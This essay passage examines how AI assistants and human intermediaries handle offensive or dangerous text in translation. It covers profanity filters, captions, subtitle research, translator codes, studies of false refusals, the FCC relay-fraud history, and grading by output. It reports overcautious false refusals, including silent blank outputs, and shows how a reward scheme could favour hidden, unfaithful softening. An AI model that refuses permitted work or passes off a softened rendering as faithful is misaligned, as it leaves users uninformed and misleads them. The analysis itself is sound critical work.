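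Microsoft's translation service gives software developers such a choice for profanity, which they can leave, mark or delete. If a tenant writes "Fix the fucking boiler", the first setting keeps the swear word and the second replaces it with a marker. The third produces "Fix the boiler", and her landlord can't tell from the translation that she swore. The softening can therefore be hidden from the reader even though the developer chose it. An app that deletes profanity should tell its users or let them choose the setting.

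A profanity filter has one advantage over a model that softens freely. It acts on particular words, so it leaves "I'll break your legs" unchanged. Marking profanity can therefore reduce offence without hiding a threat, which makes it a reasonable default for a workplace chat or a children's app.

Automatic captions often mask swear words too. Deaf viewers have objected, because hearing people can hear the word while the caption shows a blank. The argument from equal footing applies here even though viewers can see that a word has been masked. How much a deaf viewer misses depends on what is in the soundtrack.

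| Treatment of a swear word | Hearing viewer who knows the language | Deaf viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Full caption | Gets the word | Gets the word |
| Masked caption | Gets the word from the soundtrack | Knows that a word is missing |
| Softened caption | Notices that the caption differs | Has no sign of the change |
| Bleeped sound and masked caption | Knows that a word is missing | Knows that a word is missing |

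The US captioning rule for television follows the same principle, since it requires captions to match the spoken words. A broadcaster may bleep an obscenity for all viewers and show the bleep in the caption, but it shouldn't keep the word in the soundtrack and write "damn" in the caption.

The best reason to mask words in automatic captions is that speech recognition makes mistakes. If a caption turns "beach" into an insult, viewers see an insult the speaker never said. But masking the word also misleads viewers, because they will assume the speaker swore. Masking makes most sense as a setting that viewers can switch off, with a way to report errors.

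Subtitles in another language are a harder case, because many viewers prefer them milder than the dialogue. In *Taboo and sensitive language in inclusive subtitles*, Spiteri Miggiani and Cutajar (2026) showed Maltese viewers clips from American television with pairs of subtitles. The subtitles softened the offensive language, matched its impact, left it out or made it worse. The viewers clearly preferred softened swearing, whatever the type of taboo or the story, although earlier research had suggested that viewers generally accept vulgar language. They preferred blasphemy to be left out completely.

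They initially favoured the less derogatory versions of language about race, sexual orientation and mental health, but by a smaller margin than for other taboos. Their answers became more varied once the researchers asked them to reflect. This may be because a swear word often adds only emphasis, while a slur can show that a character is racist. Removing the slur from the subtitle may also make another character's anger hard to understand.

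These preferences are evidence that audiences sometimes want milder subtitles, so a subtitler who softens swearing in a comedy isn't necessarily cheating anyone. But the participants compared two versions before choosing, while someone watching at home normally sees only one. The Maltese subtitles also serve both deaf and hearing viewers, and someone who hears the English dialogue can notice that a subtitle is milder, while a deaf viewer may not know. Spiteri Miggiani and Cutajar recommend softening swear words, omitting blasphemy and deciding other sensitive language by context. A streaming service could follow that advice on one subtitle track and offer a full version on another, letting viewers choose between them as they already choose a language.

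## Declining to render

Professional codes let translators turn down a text they find repellent, but don't let them alter it. Under the 2012 code of ethics of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT), members should decline work, or offer to withdraw from it, if their beliefs or circumstances would make it hard to stay impartial. Once they accept, they may not soften, strengthen or otherwise change the message. The International Federation of Translators' 1963 Translator's Charter requires every translation to be faithful to the ideas and form of the original. It also requires translators to refuse to give a text an interpretation they don't approve of, so they have grounds to turn down a client who asks for a distorted version.

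The codes treat refusal and alteration differently because of what the client knows afterwards. If a translator hands the note back to the tenant untranslated, she knows she still needs a translation and can try a neighbour. If he gives her the polite version, she stops looking for a translation, and he has decided what she may know rather than only how to spend his own time.

An assistant's refusal has wider effects than one translator's. Translators have different consciences, so a client turned away by one can often find another. A model that refuses a text will tend to refuse it for everyone who pastes it in. And a translator may decline after hearing only the subject, but an assistant declines after processing the whole note, including the deadline and the threat, which the tenant urgently needs to know about.

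American court interpreters have to report signs of imminent harm, and a similar duty makes sense for an AI assistant. An assistant that won't translate a threatening note can still give the woman who received it a good summary: "Whoever wrote this note is threatening to injure you if you are still in your home on Sunday. I won't translate the wording, but you should show it to the police."

### When part of a text is worse than none

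An assistant can usually leave out the harmful passage, mark the gap and translate the rest, as with the weapon instructions in the tenant's note. In a few situations, it is better to refuse the whole request.

Sometimes omitting a passage would change the meaning of the rest. Suppose a woman's statement to the police says "He told me to sign", and the next sentence describes in graphic detail what he did when she wouldn't. Without that sentence, the statement reads like an account of ordinary pressure. A bracketed note can prevent the misunderstanding if it describes what is missing, but "sentence omitted" can't. An assistant that isn't willing to describe the passage should leave the whole statement to a police interpreter.

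Some texts would have almost nothing left once the harmful parts were removed. A page of weapon instructions without its materials, quantities and steps is little more than a title. Presenting that as a translation is silly, and it also gives someone who wants the instructions an outline they can use to ask for the missing words one at a time.

An assistant may have to decline a whole request because of its purpose. If the writer of the note says he wants to frighten the tenant out of her home, even a version without the slur would help him threaten her. A more ordinary reason to decline is lack of competence. AUSIT members may take on only work they are competent to do, and an assistant that barely knows a dialect should say so before it guesses whether a sentence is a threat or a joke.

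An assistant that leaves out a passage should mark where it was and say roughly how long it was and what it contained. For example, it could write "[About ten lines omitted: instructions for making a weapon]" at that point in the text. Marking the place keeps the reader from assuming that the sentences on either side were consecutive. The length and description help the reader decide whether to look for the passage elsewhere.

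Deciding how much of the reason to give is harder. A precise explanation can show a malicious user how to reword his request, while a vague one leaves an honest user unsure whether the problem was profanity or something criminal. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about declining and shouldn't present a watered-down result as complete, but it doesn't always have to explain why it declined. This is a sensible minimum for renderings, and an assistant can usually explain more. For example, from "I don't translate instructions for weapons", a chemist who works with the police can tell that he needs an official translator, while a would-be bomber learns nothing he couldn't have guessed.

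### How often models refuse

Measured refusal rates vary widely, partly because researchers tested very different texts. The lowest rates come from general-purpose sentences. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) tested translation systems on 997 sentences in every direction between English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene, or nearly 20,000 translations per system. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty responses (0.55%), and Google's PaLM-2 returned 23 (0.12%). The researchers checked every empty response and found that the source sentences touched on subjects such as racial stereotypes, sex, manslaughter, drugs or explosives. Google Translate, a conventional translation service, didn't skip the controversial sentences.

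The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish, but a content filter blocked its translation into Czech. The sentence is no more dangerous in Czech than in Polish, so the filter can't have been responding to danger in the text. An empty response is also a poor way to refuse, because the user can't tell it from a technical fault.

Refusals are much more common when the text is hateful, even if the user wants the hatred removed. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models roughly 47,000 toxic English posts from three collections and asked them only to detoxify each post while preserving its meaning. Softening a post at the user's request deceives nobody, so a refusal is normally a *false refusal*, one that the assistant's own standards don't require.

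Refusal rates ranged from 2.7%, for the Chinese model Qwen3 30B on one collection, to 32.5%, for the French model Mixtral on another. But Mixtral refused only 3.7% of the posts in the third collection, the lowest rate of any model there. A model's refusal rate is therefore not very informative without knowing what it refused.

These figures overstate how often the models openly declined. Microsoft's Phi-4 judged the outputs, and the researchers counted a rewrite that came with moral advice as a refusal, even though the user still got the polite version she asked for. GPT-4o mini was one of the nine models, so its rate was at least 2.7%, about eight times the rate at which Ferrara and colleagues saw it openly refuse to paraphrase sentences containing taboo expressions. Counting moral advice as refusal may explain part of the difference. The posts probably explain some of it too, since many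 sentences in Ferrara's collection weren't hateful.

Mixtral refused most often on HateXplain, a collection that names social groups far more often than the other two. Im and colleagues suspect that these names lead models to overestimate the harm. Only about 20% of the HateXplain posts that models refused contained a swear word, so swearing can't explain most of those refusals.

To see which groups the refusals affected, the researchers calculated a ratio for each category of target:

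*R* = (category's share of the refused posts) / (category's share of all the posts).

A ratio of 1 means that models refused the category in proportion to its size. Nationality had the highest average ratio, 1.63, so if it made up 10% of a collection, it would make up about 16% of the refusals. Religion followed at 1.49 and political ideology at 1.36, while gender and sex had a ratio of 0.81. These ratios don't adjust for the severity of the posts in each category, and refused posts generally scored higher for toxicity, so some of the apparent bias may be a response to harsher posts. If the pattern carries over to translation, a tenant who wants to read a note insulting her for where she comes from is among the people a model is most likely to refuse.

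All these models are old by the standards of December 2026. Kot and colleagues tested versions available in March 2024, and the newest models in Im and colleagues' study came out in the spring of 2025. Most of the nine are also small. The refusal rates are therefore poor estimates for today's leading assistants, which may refuse much less or in different cases. The inconsistency of the refusals is a more useful warning than the rates, and a developer can easily check for it by asking an assistant to translate the same harmless sentence into twenty languages.

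### Who bears the cost

Content moderators need translations of the posts that models are most likely to refuse to translate. Many languages lack good abuse detectors, so a company can translate posts into English and run an English detector on the result. In *Translate, then Detect*, a study from Meta, Bell and colleagues (2025) found that the best such combination beat the best detector not trained on the same kind of text in 13 of 16 languages. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, declined to translate some of the toxic posts. In an automated system like this, no person reads the refusal. If the system passes it to the detector in place of a translation, the detector may rate a very toxic post as harmless because the refusal is politely worded.

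The researchers then trained the same model further on ordinary translation examples, and refusals fell in all 17 languages they tested. Human checkers examined a sample of the posts that the original model had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated every one. They also found that the refusal-detection software overcounted refusals in some languages. In Levantine Arabic, only 40% of the outputs it flagged were real refusals.

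The retraining improved abuse detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of training data, but detection got worse in some smaller languages. Reducing refusals therefore doesn't always make a model's translations more useful. The experiment measured only refusals that moderators wanted to avoid, so it doesn't show whether the retrained model would also translate complete weapon instructions. A developer would want to know that before using the same method on a public assistant.

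Refusals to translate harmful text may also make it harder to build cautious models in other languages. For *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), Paul, Kamath and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia translated English training data into Hindi. About 5% of the data was unsafe material, which they needed to teach a Hindi model what to refuse. Language models often refuse to translate such material, so the researchers used Google's conventional translation service for it. Their method was meant to improve on this kind of tool, which tends to damage computer code and formatting. They didn't measure how often models refused.

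Victims and their lawyers usually have relatively few texts and a deadline. Suppose a lawyer applying for a protective order has two hundred messages from her client's former husband and uses an AI assistant to find the threats before she pays a certified translator. If the assistant openly refuses to translate eight messages, she at least knows where to start. If it returns blanks instead, including for some harmless messages about a gas explosion on the news, she has to pay for a translation of every message it left blank or risk missing a threat.

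Someone who receives a threat generally needs a better translation than someone who sends one. The man who wrote the note to the tenant probably loses less from a refusal than anyone, because he needs only one frightening sentence, and a clumsy version from a dictionary will still frighten her. The tenant needs to know whether he means this Sunday or an unspecified one, and whether he actually wrote "break your legs".

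### Operators who may not refuse a call

American telephone relay services have operated under a near-ban on refusal. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, they let people with hearing or speech disabilities use the telephone. In the typed version, the caller types a message, and an operator reads it aloud to the other person and types the spoken reply.

The Federal Communications Commission regulates these services. Its *Mandatory minimum standards* (2020) forbid operators from intentionally altering a conversation, refusing a call or limiting its length. Operators must relay everything verbatim unless the user asks for a summary or sign language interpretation. With narrow exceptions, they may not disclose what anyone said or keep a record of it after the call.

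The duty to relay verbatim applies only as far as it is consistent with laws on the use of telephone company facilities for illegal purposes. On a generous reading, an operator could stop voicing the words of a caller who was plainly committing fraud. But the separate ban on refusing calls doesn't include this qualification. When the FCC faced a wave of fraud, it treated operators as having no such power and asked whether it should change the rules to give them one.

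The FCC made the rule strict to put relay users on an equal footing with hearing people, who can have any conversation they like without a third person deciding whether to allow it. The FCC's *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Relay Service And Video Relay Service* (2006) calls the operators "invisible conduits".

In April 2002, the FCC recognised a form of relay in which the caller types over the internet and an operator reads the words aloud. Calls from a traditional text telephone had shown the relay centre the caller's number, but an internet call gave the centre no information about the caller. Hearing people, usually abroad, then began to pose as deaf customers. They ordered goods that were easy to resell, paid with stolen cards and had the goods shipped overseas.

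According to a summary of the notice by the FCC (2006), relay operators "can often identify" fraudulent calls. The caller might offer several card numbers, give his first and last names in the wrong order, know little about the product and never haggle over the price. Operators still had to complete these calls. Merchants lost money and some began to reject all relay calls, which also hurt the deaf customers whom the rule protected, as the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2013) notes.

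The FCC considered letting operators end suspicious calls, but mainly tightened the rules on who could make calls. The Federal Register (2012) sets out most of the steps.

| Date | What changed for callers |
|---|---|
| April 2002 | Internet relay begins to receive federal recognition, and callers can remain anonymous |
| June 2008 | The FCC requires users to register and have a ten-digit number |
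| December 2008 | Providers must verify names and addresses, but let new users call while they do so |
| November 2009 | The deadline for registration passes |
| June 2012 | New users can call only the emergency number, 911, until the provider has verified them |
| April 2014 | The FCC suspends the exception for 911 calls for a year |

Registration did little while unverified "guests" could still call. Some stayed in the directory for long periods and called repeatedly. In March 2012 the government sued AT&T, one of the providers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Lawsuit Against AT&T in Telecommunications Relay Services Fraud Case*, fraudulent foreign callers made up to 95% of the company's internet relay calls. The News Tribune reported that this figure covered the period since November 2009, when registration should have begun to keep such callers out.

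A public fund paid relay providers about $1.30 for every minute of conversation, regardless of who was talking. In a lawsuit that began with a former operator at one of AT&T's call centres, the government alleged that AT&T had knowingly chosen a weak registration system because it feared losing the fraudulent calls. AT&T replied that it had followed the rules. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. alleges fraud in AT&T Internet calling service for the deaf* (2012), a spokesman compared relay with the post and email, which people can also misuse, and said that the FCC required the company to complete all calls from customers who identified themselves as disabled.

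When the FCC ended guest access in June 2012, consumer groups didn't object, but they asked that providers finish verifying new users within 72 hours. The FCC refused to set a limit. Most existing users had already registered, so it judged that the fraud did more damage than delaying a few honest newcomers would.

The FCC kept the exception for 911 because blocking a real emergency call could cost a life. Callers then used the exception to report invented emergencies, some of which sent armed police teams to the homes of innocent people. The FCC's *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Relay Service* (2014) suspended the exception after Sprint, another provider, reported that a very high percentage of these calls came from unregistered users. Verified users could still call 911 through relay. A developer who exempts anyone claiming to be the victim of a threat could expect some similar abuse.

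### What the relay rules suggest for assistants

The relay case supports controls outside the conversation, because the FCC could restrict who called without changing what operators did with their words. The 2020 edition of its standards still required operators to relay calls verbatim and barred them from refusing calls, so a verified deaf caller could be as rude, private or foolish on the telephone as anyone else. If operators had hung up on suspicious callers, they would have had to judge every deaf shopper by signs such as not haggling, even though most people don't haggle when they buy a camera.

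But these controls were slow. In the six years between the FCC's notice and the end of guest access, operators went on voicing orders they often recognised as fraudulent. The controls also depended on companies that, if the government was right, earned money from the calls they were supposed to stop. A developer whose income grows with usage has a weaker version of the same incentive. Near-total bans on refusal are easier to defend if someone other than the provider checks that the outside controls work.

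Registration would also achieve less for an assistant. Internet relay serves people in the United States who have a hearing or speech disability, so checking eligibility excludes most fraudsters. Almost everyone is eligible to use a translation tool, including the man who wrote the note. Knowing his name might deter him or help the police later, but the assistant still wouldn't know why he wants the translation. Registration could also deter the tenant, if she fears that a company will share her details with the immigration authorities.

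A developer can look for patterns of use instead, such as an account that has translated the same threat for thirty recipients. Relay providers could do little of this because operators couldn't keep a record of what callers said, a rule that protected deaf callers' privacy at some cost to merchants. Developers who monitor accounts give up some user privacy to detect misuse, and users who paste in medical letters or legal statements have good reason to care how long the company keeps them.

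Refusing to relay a phone call also takes more from the person than refusing to translate a dangerous passage. If a relay operator hangs up, a deaf person loses the call and may have no other practical way to make it. A user loses very little when an assistant leaves ten lines of weapon instructions out of a translation. The argument for almost never refusing is therefore strong for live interpreting and ordinary letters, but much weaker for the few texts that are dangerous in anyone's hands.

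### Judging the output

OpenAI's 2025 paper on *safe completions* proposes a way to avoid many refusals. Under the older approach, a model learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. This works badly when the purpose of a question is unclear, as with one about igniting fireworks. The newer training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is based on the model's output instead and rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits.

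In simplified form, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. An answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can earn something for helpfulness if it explains itself and suggests a safe alternative.

When a model answers an open question, it can leave out harmful details. For example, it can explain how professionals set off fireworks without giving the figures that a bomb-maker would want. It has much less freedom when translating, because the source text determines what the output should contain. If the source is a threat and the training rewards mild answers, the translation that earns the highest reward may be an unfaithful one.

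Invented scores for the tenant's note show how this could happen. In one column of rewards, the helpfulness grader sees only the request and the output. In the other, the grader also compares the output with the note.

| Output | Safety score | Helpfulness, note unseen | Reward, note unseen | Helpfulness, note compared | Reward, note compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rendering | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
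| Softened rendering | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Rendering with a marked change | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

A grader who doesn't see the original note prefers "Please move out by Sunday to avoid trouble", which reads well and offends nobody. A grader who compares it with the note ranks it last. Training on outputs can therefore encourage hidden softening unless someone checks renderings against their sources and penalises unmarked changes.

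Even with that check, the full rendering scores lower than the marked change because the slur and the threat reduce its safety score. That is reasonable if the safety score is supposed to measure how harsh the text is. If it measures added harm, a private translation for the person who received the note should score close to 1, and the full rendering then scores higher overall. OpenAI's exception for transformation tasks suggests measuring added harm, but a safety grader who sees only the translation can't apply that exception.

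The output-based standard fits the weapon instructions best, because their danger depends little on who asked. For "I'll break your legs", an assistant still has to consider whether the tenant or the writer is asking.
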